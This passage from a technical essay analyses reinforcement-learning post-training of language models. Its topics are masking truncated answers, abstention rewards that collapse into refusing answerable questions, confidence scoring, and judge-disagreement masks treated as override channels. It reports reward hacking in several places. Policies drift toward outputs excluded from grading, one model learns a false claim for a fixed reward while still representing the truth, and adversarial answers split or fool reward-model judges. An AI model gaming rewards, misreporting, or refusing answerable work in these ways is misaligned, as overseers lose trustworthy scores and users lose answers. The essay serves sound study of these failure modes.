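Other groups got better results from masking than Skywork did. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages, raising the length limit from 8K to 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. At each stage of the mathematics training, they compared masking with a penalty. Masking gave a clear benefit at 8K, where about 30% of answers initially ran over, a smaller benefit at 16K and almost none at 24K. At 32K it did harm. They argue that a short limit cuts off many good answers, so the penalty is mostly noise, whereas at a long limit the penalty teaches the model to be concise.

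The last stage has the most detailed figures. The table gives scores on two years of AIME and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with the tested model's output limited to 32K or 64K tokens.

| Benchmark | Masked, 32K | Penalized, 32K | Masked, 64K | Penalized, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
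| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The model trained with the mask gained slightly more from the extra length on three of the four benchmarks, which suggests that some of its unfinished answers would have been correct if completed. It still did not catch up on any of them. Most of the gaps are small, and the paper reports a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for an AIME 2024 score, so the consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence than the size of any one.

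This contradicts Skywork's finding less directly than it seems to. Liu, Yang and colleagues judged the mask by benchmark scores, which a mask can improve while also removing the pressure to finish. At 8K, the gain from dropping a noisy penalty may have outweighed the loss of that pressure. The two groups also started from different models, and Skywork saw no gain at 8K.

The results in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) are harder to explain simply as policies learning to be excluded. They trained two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with limits of 8K, 16K and 20K tokens. Masking helped substantially at 8K and much less at 20K, as in the Nvidia study. Models trained with the mask wrote longer answers than those trained without it at the 20K limit, but shorter ones at 8K. The 8K result contrasts with Skywork's experiment, where masking was associated with more truncation.

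The difference might come from how hard the training problems were for each model. If the Qwen3 models usually answered theirs correctly, the three-outcome calculation would predict a falling share of masked answers for them and a rising share for Skywork's weaker starting model. Nobody has tested this, and the two setups differ in other ways, including the training algorithm.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that many of the overlong answers at 20K were endless repetitive text. When they trained an instruction-tuned model without the mask, the share of overlong answers with such text grew, but with the mask it fell and stayed low. If the policy had been learning to reach the limit in the easiest way, we would expect more looping under the mask, since repetition readily fills space. However, they measured looping as a share of overlong answers, which could fall even while the total number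 of overlong answers rose.

### A mask with conditions

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tried a compromise for coding models, which they call MicroCoder-GRPO. It computes the advantage over the whole group and multiplies it by a switch:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}\,(1-M_i)$$

An answer is masked ($M_i = 1$) only if it reached the maximum length, it is either correct or incomplete, its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, and a random draw selects it, with probability $\rho$. Otherwise it keeps its ordinary advantage.

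The repetition condition blocks the easiest way to manufacture the evidence, although a loop with small variations would still pass. The random draw makes the fallback unreliable, because at $\rho=0.3$ a long unfinished answer that meets the other conditions still receives the full penalty 70% of the time.

Higher masking rates made answers lengthen faster, settle closer to the length limit, and vary less. Masking 30% of the eligible answers produced growth about as fast as masking every truncated one. With complete masking, accuracy rose quickly and then fell rapidly. Training was more stable with the conditional mask than with either complete masking or no mask, and final accuracy was higher. Complete masking lacks both the random draw and the other conditions, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made training more stable.

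The 30% result is hard to explain if answers grow because masking spares them a penalty. Under this rule, the expected penalty on a long answer is still 70% of the full one, so if relief from the penalty were the main cause and worked in proportion, answers should have grown much more slowly than under complete masking. Either a little relief is enough, or something else was making the answers longer. The second explanation has some support, since Li and colleagues found that Qwen3 models write increasingly long answers to coding problems during training with ordinary GRPO, which has no mask.

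### Other explanations for longer answers

Longer reasoning is often better. In the middle stages of the Nvidia training, answers got longer as scores rose, which Liu, Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the model was thinking longer about harder problems. Li and colleagues found that final accuracy was higher with higher length limits, and that harder coding problems got longer answers. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that, in its collection of reasoning traces on AIME problems, discarding traces longer than 12,000 words improved accuracy over keeping them all, but accuracy collapsed with a cutoff of 5,000 words, and especially with one of 2,000. A policy that moves from 3,000 words to 8,000 may therefore be learning something useful, even if a training limit cuts off many of its answers.

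If the extra length in a masked run were useful, however, it should improve accuracy when the model has room to finish. It did not in Skywork's test at 32K, and in Nvidia's last stage the masked model remained behind the unmasked one even at 64K. Much of the length also appears to have been unnecessary. After its first stage of training without a mask, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B was about as accurate at 32K as the model Skywork used for its masking comparison, but its answers averaged 5.4K tokens instead of 12.5K.

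Standard GRPO also has a length bias. It averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, and the policy drifts toward longer wrong answers. This could contribute to length growth in runs that use the standard formula. It is unlikely to explain Skywork's result, because Skywork's recipe removes that averaging and the three runs differed only in the mask.

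A third possible explanation is that masking leaves less data in each update, though this bears more on the failure to learn than on the length itself. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which normal reasoning often hit the length limit, so the mask dropped most of the batch. Too few answers remained in each group to show any difference in reward, and learning stalled, but the loss didn't show it. He et al. likewise suggest that a smaller effective batch may be why the mask brought no improvement at 32K. But a smaller batch would only slow learning. It would not explain why the share of truncated answers climbed, and in Skywork's case the climb came first and shrank the batch.

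On balance, Skywork's run is a convincing case of a policy drifting toward outputs that a mask excludes from training, because it had the right comparison runs and the extra length brought no benefit. It is not evidence that the model was trying to avoid being graded, and it doesn't show whether the answers that exceeded the length limit were mainly ones the model would have got wrong, as Cursor reports for the broken calls. To find out, one could let a sample of truncated answers continue past the limit and grade them. If most were right, the limit would be too short. If the share that were wrong or never ended kept growing during training, the policy would be learning to be excluded.

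The blogger kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, objects to the practice on more general grounds. Users of the finished model have no filter that removes overlong or repetitive answers, so training with such a filter optimizes the policy for conditions it will not meet in use, and does not directly discourage the behaviour the designers wanted to avoid. Verma, however, recommends masking when truncation is rare and abnormal. When truncation is common, he would raise the length limit, and in either case he would track the fraction of the batch that each exclusion rule drops. That fraction is easy to log, and in Skywork's run it would have risen steadily while accuracy on the remaining answers appeared to improve.

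## Abstaining: what happens when opting out has a fixed payoff

Many groups train language models to say "I don't know" by giving that reply a fixed score instead of grading it. Abstaining is the simplest way for a model to opt out of the specified objective, and the easiest to measure. As with an override, the model receives a different payoff from the one its answer would have received. Cursor's model did something similar when it asked clarifying questions to put off a risky edit.

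Abstaining differs from triggering an override in two ways. Designers openly permit abstention and often want it, so a model that abstains is not faking anything. The model also doesn't need to produce enough evidence to meet a threshold, because abstaining always earns the fixed score. Abstention therefore shows how a policy responds to the payoff of an override channel, but not how it would learn to produce the evidence.

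### Chow's threshold

A common scoring rule gives +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model's answer is right with probability $q$, answering is worth on average

$$m=q-\lambda(1-q)=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$$

This exceeds the payoff of 0 for abstaining when $q>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is Chow's threshold. In the earlier payoff condition, $m$ replaces $H$, the fallback $F$ is 0, and the trigger always works.

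With λ = 1, the model should answer whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. With λ = 4.5, it should answer only when that chance is above 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 under the first rule and 0.7 − 1.35 = −0.65 under the second, so a model that maximises its expected score answers under the first and abstains under the second.

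### How training can overshoot the threshold

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that gradient training can miss this threshold badly. Under certain conditions, the model drifts toward refusing every question, including those it nearly always gets right.

Their analysis starts with a gate. Before answering, the model chooses between answering and refusing, and a logit $v$ sets the probability of answering, $\sigma(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$. The expected score is $\sigma(v)\,m$, and its slope with respect to $v$ is

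$$\sigma'(v)\,m,\qquad \sigma'(v)=\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))$$

The factor $\sigma'(v)$ is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. Training therefore changes a nearly closed gate very slowly, whatever the payoff for answering.

Training often includes a second force, a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as. We would expect it to pull a closing gate back open. But if the gate started at $v_0$ and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the combined slope is

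$$\sigma'(v)\,\bigl[\,m-\beta(v-v_0)\,\bigr]$$

so the same factor shrinks the reward gradient and the pull of the penalty together. The penalty does grow inside the bracket as $v$ moves away from $v_0$, but at ordinary weights it grows too slowly to matter. With $\beta=0.01$ and $m=-1$, the two terms balance only after $v$ has fallen by 100, when the probability of answering is around $10^{-43}$.

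This does harm mainly because questions share parameters in a real model, so a push to close the gate on one question tends to close it on others. If each question had its own gate, gates would close on questions below Chow's threshold and open on the rest. Suppose, as in Che and colleagues' experiments, that four-fifths of the training questions are hard ones the model gets right about 25% of the time, and the rest are easy ones it gets right about 95% of the time. At λ = 4.5, the expected score for answering is −3.1 on a hard question and +0.7 on an easy one, or −2.4 on average across the set. Closing the gate everywhere raises that average to 0. Answering only the easy questions would raise it further, to about 0.15, but the shared push closes the gate before the policy learns to separate them from the hard ones.

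The proof needs three conditions. Answering every question must lose score on average, meaning average accuracy is below Chow's threshold. The gate must distinguish questions using a shared bounded signal, such as a confidence value between 0 and 1. And abstention must be a discrete choice that the model makes during training. Within the class of models the proof covers, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse.

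To estimate the speed, let $p$ be the probability of answering and $D$ the average loss from an answer. When $p$ is small, the logit falls at a rate of about $Dp$, so $p$ falls at about $Dp^2$, which gives $p\approx 1/(Dt)$ after training time $t$. The mean reward is $-Dp$, or roughly $-1/t$. Che and colleagues prove a more careful version, with logarithmic factors, that holds for a long but finite stretch of training.

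On a training dashboard, this collapse looks like success because the reward starts well below zero, climbs quickly and levels off near zero, as it might for a model that was learning to avoid mistakes. A plot of the share of questions answered would show the collapse immediately.

### What GRPO does to the penalty

The calculation above assumes a plain policy gradient. When answers are rare, GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether λ is 4.5 or 1, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the penalty. A lone right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65.

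The net push on the gate is then proportional to $q-(1-q)=2q-1$, which changes sign at $q=1/2$ for any λ. Once answers are rare, GRPO therefore trains the model as though the threshold were 50%, even if the designers set it at 82%. On the question with 70% accuracy, training now pushes the model toward answering, although each answer loses 0.65 on average. When answers are common, the threshold stays at 82%. Che and colleagues therefore predict that, on questions with accuracy between 50% and 82%, a policy with separate gates would settle at roughly one answer per group, so the group size would determine how often the model abstains. In tests on a small gate fitted to recorded answers, the push among rare answers was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

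When the policy answers one time in a thousand, all eight outputs abstain in 99.2% of groups, and those groups give no update. *DAPO* discards them and samples new ones. This takes more samples per update and leaves the expected push per sample unchanged, so it doesn't prevent the collapse.

### The collapse in two language models

Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models on trivia questions, with Chow's threshold at 0.818. They restricted the first token to either answer or refuse, so they could read the probability of answering directly. They used an advantage estimator without GRPO's division, so that division can't be the cause.

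On 500 held-out questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so training had made it abstain without removing its knowledge.

A control run shows that losses on the hard questions closed the gate and cut off the reward signal from the easy ones. The researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept their KL penalty and the same random draws, and the median stayed at 1.000 throughout. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient measured zero and the gradient of the KL penalty on the gate was below $2\times10^{-10}$. In the control, the reward gradient had a norm of 108.

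The 7-billion-parameter model, in a single run, started out more cautious and answered only 51% of its answerable questions when it had the option to refuse. Its gate also collapsed by step 10, and the median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. By the end of the run the median had returned to 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65. The theory predicts this recovery once the model has slowly learned to tell which questions are worth answering. The collapsed state is therefore a long plateau, and many training runs would stop before the model recovered.

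These experiments are strong evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence of how often it occurs, because the researchers chose the mix of questions to meet their first condition and gave the model an unusually clear choice between two options.

### Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in models that write out their refusals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, using scores of +1, 0 and −1. Abstention rose steeply in the first steps while accuracy fell. At a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on everything and stopped learning.

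They trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.75, so before normalization each abstention has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25. Early in training, this was the most common type of group that mixed abstentions with other outputs. In such a group, any abstention reward above the score for a wrong answer, even a negative one, favours abstention.

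Che and colleagues' first condition appears to hold here too. Before training, the model answered 38.7% of the questions correctly and 55.3% incorrectly, so about 41% of its attempts were right, below the 50% threshold. But the run that Gao and colleagues report as their baseline, with the same scores, ended at 53.6% abstention rather than collapsing.

### A small change in the abstention reward

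Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the abstention reward in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, keeping the scores at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. If the abstention reward is $a$ and the model's answer has probability $q$ of being correct, answering has the higher expected reward when $2q-1>a$, so the break-even accuracy is $(1+a)/2$.

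| Abstention reward | Break-even accuracy | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

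Break-even accuracy explains much of the pattern. At −0.5, a random guess among four options does as well as abstaining, and neither model abstained. Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. Qwen's accuracy was therefore above break-even in all four rows, while Granite's was above it in the first two and below it in the last two, which were the only two runs where abstention took over. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be noise.

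When abstaining earned a reward of 0, Granite did become more selective. About 71% of the answers it still gave were right, compared with 47% before training. However, it gave about two-thirds fewer right answers than before.

The payoff alone does not determine how often a model abstains. When Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite to abstain on questions it had got wrong before applying reinforcement learning, its abstention rate on MedMCQA stayed between 4% and 8% for rewards from −0.5 to 0.1, which the break-even rule does not explain. On open-ended mathematics problems, the same fine-tuning had the opposite effect. At a reward of −0.25, the fine-tuned model abstained on 81.2% of problems after reinforcement learning, while the model without this fine-tuning went from abstaining on 0.03% to abstaining on none. Reinforcement learning could hardly increase a reply that the model almost never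 gave, but fine-tuning made abstention common enough to reinforce.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the comparison with average accuracy more directly, on grade-school mathematics. Their model got 70.1% of its answers right before training, which puts the break-even penalty at 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. At a penalty of about 9, two runs collapsed into claiming ignorance. In the one run at about 3, slightly past break-even, the model kept answering, probably because it became more accurate during training, which raised the average value of an answer before the model could stop answering.

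### Runs where abstention rewards worked

The same scores of +1, 0 and −1 have also given good results. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that TruthRL, an earlier method that uses them with GRPO, cut hallucinations by 19.1%. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because GRPO's distortion of the penalty has no effect at λ = 1, and average accuracy may well exceed 50% with curated questions or retrieved documents. In the MedMCQA sweep, Qwen at a reward of 0.3 answered 10.3% of questions wrongly, compared with 27.3% for the untrained model with an "I don't know" option, but its right answers also fell, from 65.4% to 48.0%.

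Several newer methods make the payoff for abstaining depend on the question. In KARL, if any answer in the group is right, abstentions and wrong answers both score −1. If none is right, abstentions score +1. To get past the early trap, the first stage of training uses a plain reward on half the data, giving 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, so groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions produce no update. On Natural Questions, Llama ended with 42.7% right, 16.7% wrong and 40.6% abstentions, compared with 34.9%, 11.5% and 53.6% for fixed scores. When the first stage used the plain reward on all the data, the model stopped abstaining altogether, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

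Pan and colleagues set the value of abstaining at $1-2\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. It is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all do. Using this value directly as the reward makes training reinforce right answers less on hard questions, where they are rare and most useful. In a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, $\hat p$ is 0.25 and each abstention earns 0.5. The group's average is then 0, compared with −0.25 if abstentions scored 0, so the right answer's advantage before normalization drops from 1.25 to 1. TIAR avoids this by computing the advantages from the ordinary scores and adding $1-2\hat p$ to the abstentions' advantages afterwards. With one run per model, it made a modest gain, beating fixed scores on the quality of abstention in 17 of 31 test sets with almost the same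 accuracy.

Both methods judge how hard a question is from the policy's own current answers, so the policy can influence its own fallback. Under KARL's scores, a group that abstains on an easy question earns as much as one that answers it perfectly, because the abstaining group contains no right answer to show that the question was solvable. Gao and colleagues do not report that training exploited this, and GRPO gives no update to a group with identical scores. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, closes off this influence by estimating difficulty from a checkpoint saved before the abstention training begins. It also adds a penalty when abstention threatens to take over a batch.

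### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Training scores the reported confidence, and the designers apply the abstention threshold only when they deploy the model.

The Brier rule scores the model's reported probability of being right, $c$, as $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability is $q$, the slope of the expected score with respect to $c$ is $2(q-c)$, so training moves $c$ toward $q$ from either side. Statisticians call such a rule proper because reporting the true probability gives the highest expected score. The slope has no gate factor that vanishes as answers become rare. Because the model always answers, training keeps getting feedback on whether the answers are right.

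On its own, the Brier rule gives a model another way to opt out of a hard question, which is to answer wrongly on purpose and report zero confidence. This earns a reward of 1, while a model that tries to answer and reports its true accuracy $q$ earns $1-q(1-q)$ on average, or 0.79 at $q=0.3$. Che and colleagues add a reward for right answers, weighted more heavily than the Brier term, so that greater accuracy always increases the expected reward.

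*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the Brier rule alone fell to almost zero accuracy, and that some models trained on faulty rules replied "Unknown" with confidence 0. Adding a reward for correct answers, weighted equally with the Brier term, mostly restored accuracy. When the Brier term had twice the weight, accuracy fell selectively on questions with some source documents removed. Compared with training on correctness alone, it dropped from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy ones and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones. Under that rule, a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0 earns about 0, which amounts to a fixed payoff for opting out even though the rule has no explicit abstention option. An honest attempt with probability $q$ of being right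 earns $q(2q-1)$ on average, which is negative when $q$ is below 50%.

With the correctness reward included, Che and colleagues' repair worked in the setting where the gate had collapsed. For the smaller model, the share of answerable questions that cleared the threshold rose from 0.47 to about 0.8, and accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69. The larger model reached 0.98 and 0.94, respectively. A small added layer read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiments do not show that confidence written in words would behave as well. In simulations, making the score constant below the threshold during training brought back a region with no gradient, and the reported confidence moved to the threshold.

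Another option is to leave the answering model unchanged and have a separate network decide when to abstain. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to estimate, as the model writes, the chance that its final answer will be right. The network stops the model when that chance falls below the value of abstaining. On olympiad mathematics problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it always answered. With 90% of attempts stopped, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for simpler stopping rules. The language model never trains on the abstention reward, so it cannot learn to seek that reward.

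### Which lessons apply to override evidence

The comparison of payoffs carries over directly to override channels, and the effect of shared parameters probably does too. Drift should eventually make the policy selective about triggering the override, but the 1.5B runs show that a habit learned on hard prompts can first spread to prompts where the ordinary objective gives high reward. Designers should not count on a KL penalty to prevent this, since any two-way choice between kinds of output involves the same factor $\sigma'(v)$. The exact 1/t law is less likely to hold, because override evidence is usually a matter of degree, many different outputs can produce it, and a reviewer's scores vary, while the score for abstaining is fixed.

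Unlike abstention, the option with a fixed reward in Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments can be a false claim. In their logic puzzles, a model says whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. Saying that it follows earns a fixed reward without proof, while saying that it doesn't earns a larger reward, but only if a checker accepts the supporting work. The model can therefore earn the fixed reward by falsely saying that the goal follows. No run ended in collapse to this false claim when honest attempts earned more on average at the start of training, but the claim came to dominate when they earned clearly less. In ten collapsed models, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before training could still distinguish puzzles where the goal follows from those where it doesn't. So training can teach a model to make a false claim for the reward while the model still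 represents the truth. This is closer to manufacturing evidence than abstention is, though the claim did not have to convince anyone.

Their results also suggest introducing an override late. On the harder puzzles, models trained at an unfavourable ratio from the start fell to 4–15% honest answers. Models trained first with a reward only for checked work and then moved to the same ratio stayed at least 67% honest, because by then their honest attempts succeeded more often.

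The confidence report is harder to transfer. A policy could report how likely it is that the objective is wrong for a given output, and a proper scoring rule could reward accurate reports. But trivia questions come with an answer key, and Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade. It usually takes a careful human audit to establish whether an objective misses its designers' intent. If the auditors can be misled, the scoring rule rewards predicting their mistakes.

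## Disagreement among judges and reward models as override evidence

Careful human audits are expensive, so designers often use the gap between two automatic scores for the same answer as override evidence instead. Two scorers trained on similar examples tend to agree on answers like those examples, but on unfamiliar answers they have to extrapolate and can diverge. A wide gap therefore suggests that at least one score is unreliable.

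Disagreement between reward models is a coarse sign of low quality. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed, and compared their disagreement with the score of a larger reward model, used as a proxy for true quality. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers from a policy trained to make the two models disagree. Disagreement can therefore identify extreme cases, but a small gap between scores is weak evidence that an ordinary answer is good.

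Even a wide gap between two scorers doesn't show which one is right. If one made a mistake that the other caught, there may be nothing wrong with the objective. If both make the same mistake, there is no gap.

### How RaRE masks disputed answers

RaRE, the two-judge method from the first section, is the clearest example of an override channel triggered by disagreement. It measures the gap between the two ratings as a share of the largest possible gap, and gives each disputed answer the mean reward of the group's undisputed answers. The group's mean reward therefore equals that of the undisputed answers, so training compares every other answer only with them. This is the same rule as masking a sample and leaving it out of the average, the variant under which Skywork's truncated answers multiplied.

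If training also divides by the standard deviation, substituting the mean for masked answers differs slightly from removing them, because the substituted values shrink the spread. With two of eight answers masked, the remaining advantages are about 15% larger than if the two had been removed. The paper's formula includes this division, but its listed training settings turn reward scaling off, and the two rules then give identical advantages.

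The three-outcome calculation extends to graded scores. If undisputed answer $k$ has probability $\pi_k$ and advantage $A_k$, one expected step changes the log-probability of a disputed answer, to first order, by

$$\Delta\log\pi_{\text{disputed}}\approx-\sum_k \pi_k^2A_k$$

Disputed answers gain ground when the policy's most common undisputed answers score below average, and lose ground when the common ones are good.

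It is unknown whether this happened in RaRE, because Liu and colleagues report the disputed share only as an average over all training steps. A rise in that share during a run would have been the first sign of manufactured evidence.

They inspected some of the disputed answers from four later runs, which paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model. One answer addressed whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the answer argued that overriding her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Because the rubric was explicit, the gap came from GPT-4o-mini's failure to apply it. Over the four runs, the mask removed 25.35% of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.61% of those removed.

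A policy could trigger this channel by writing answers that satisfy a lenient judge but not a strict one, which is much easier than showing that an objective misrepresents its designers' intent. Suppose the undisputed answers in a group average 4 on the five-point scale. An answer that both judges rate 1 is 3 points below average. If the policy wins over only the lenient judge and the ratings become 4 and 1, simple averaging gives 2.5, still 1.5 points below the group, but the mask treats the answer as average. In a weak group that averages 2, simple averaging would put the same answer 0.5 points above the others, and the mask again treats it as average. Compared with simple averaging, the mask makes fooling one judge less rewarding in weak groups and removes a penalty for it in strong ones. Liu and colleagues note a related drawback, that the mask can discard exactly the cases in which one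 judge correctly flags a safety problem.

### How strong the evidence for the mask is

The mask raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a language model grades against rubrics. The judges in training were Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. The best policy trained with a single judge scored 0.339, and its 95% interval (0.329–0.349) overlaps with that of the masked policy (0.337–0.357). When a model from a different family regraded the same answers, the masked policy scored 0.322, below the 0.332 of a policy trained with DeepSeek alone. The full RaRE method, which pairs DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini and also gives more weight to the more confident judge, reached 0.364 and came first under both graders.

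The search for a threshold gives another reason for caution. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, the first pair of judges produced these results:

| Threshold | Average share masked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |

These judges gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10. A gap of two points is 0.22 of the range and a gap of three is 0.33, so thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 mask the same answers. Yet the two runs differ by 0.029. This is most likely chance variation between training runs, which the published intervals don't include because they come from resampling the prompts. The difference is more than three times the mask's lead over the best single judge and nearly as large as its gain over averaging. The result at a threshold of 0.35, where masking 2% of the answers did worse than masking none,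 also looks like noise.

In the same pair of runs, one rule masked 9% of the answers in one run and 5% in the other. So the amount of disagreement seems to depend on the policy that training happens to produce, and not only on the questions and the judges. This suggests that a policy may be able to influence the evidence.

Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on GPT-4o-mini's ratings alone and used the second judge only for the mask. The policy scored 0.342 with the mask and 0.339 without it. On science questions, where the best threshold masked 24% of the answers, the full method's lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

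### Policies trained to produce disagreement

A policy can learn to make scorers disagree if training rewards disagreement. Exploration researchers train for this on purpose, because an agent that seeks out disagreement among its models finds what they have yet to learn. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019), five networks predict what an agent will observe after each action, and the variance of their predictions is the agent's only reward. Without seeing the game score, the agent explored Atari games about as well as, or slightly better than, agents using the best earlier methods. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan toward situations it has not yet visited where it expects disagreement.

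Bukharin and colleagues did something similar with language, and closer to an override. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write answers that a target reward model scores above average and a second one scores low. The training reward was

$$R_1-\lambda R_2$$

with $\lambda$ of about 10, and a lower reward if $R_1$ fell below a preset level. Against three leading reward models, human judges agreed that 79% to 100% of the resulting answers were worse than the answers the target had ranked below them. The policies found a different weakness in each target. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Each of these is the kind of answer that would split a pair of judges.

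The training reward was disagreement itself, or something close to it, as in the experiment by Formenti and colleagues, so these results don't show that the weaker incentive of a mask would be enough to produce the same behavior.

Disagreement can also rise when the policy has no incentive to cause it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models, built from five separately pretrained networks, on the same preference data. The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but as a policy trained against one of them, they agreed less and less about how to rank its answers. This happened especially when the KL penalty was weak and when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. The policy was producing increasingly unfamiliar text, so the reward models had to extrapolate. As with any other trigger, a rising override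 rate therefore can't be called manufactured without a comparison run.

### What happens when the judges keep learning

In exploration research, an agent rewarded for disagreement among its models loses that reward in situations it has visited, because the models train on what happened there and their predictions converge. The agent then has to explore elsewhere to earn more. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a language model learning mathematics. The policy received a bonus when several value heads, small networks that estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, disagreed with each other. The heads trained on the policy's own answers, and the average bonus fell steadily during the run even though the policy was rewarded for keeping it high.

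Designers could protect an override channel by collecting the disputed answers, finding out how good they are and retraining the judges on them, so that a trick that once split the judges stops working. In terms of the payoff condition, this lowers $p$, the chance that a contrived output triggers the override, until the policy no longer gains from contriving one. Bukharin and colleagues give the best evidence for this. They added about 1,000 adversarial answers to the reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and retrained it. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. The process took three times as much compute as ordinary training.

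RaRE would not get this protection, because its judges are fixed. Retraining also has to keep pace with the policy, and there are far more ways to write an answer that causes disagreement than situations in a simulated robot's world. Bukharin and colleagues found that their adversarial answers were not very diverse, and that adding too many of them made the final policy worse. If retraining removes one way to cause disagreement, the policy may just find another, as an exploring agent is meant to do.

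Some disagreement will survive any amount of retraining, but randomness doesn't always cause it. Pathak and colleagues point out that models trained to minimise squared error all converge on the average outcome, even when the outcome is random. Five models of a fair coin, scored as 0 or 1, will each end up predicting 0.5. Each prediction is then off by half a point on every toss, but the models agree, so an agent rewarded for disagreement has no incentive to keep watching the coin. The override channel stays open when the noise is in the judges' ratings rather than in the outcomes. A language model that samples its rating at random may give the same answer a 3 today and a 5 tomorrow, so two such judges will sometimes differ by chance however long they train. Using each judge's expected rating, as the full RaRE method does, removes this source of disagreement.

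Disagreement caused by differences of taste is harder to remove. Suppose half of all readers rate blunt medical advice 5 and the other half rate it 1. Two judges trained on everyone's ratings will both predict 3, which hides the split. If each judge is trained on a different half, one will predict 5 and the other 1, and more data will only make those predictions more certain. A policy that learns to be blunt would then have a permanent way to trigger the override. The evidence would be genuine in one sense, since people do disagree about such answers, but the policy would be producing it because of how training treats disputed answers.

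### When the judges share an error

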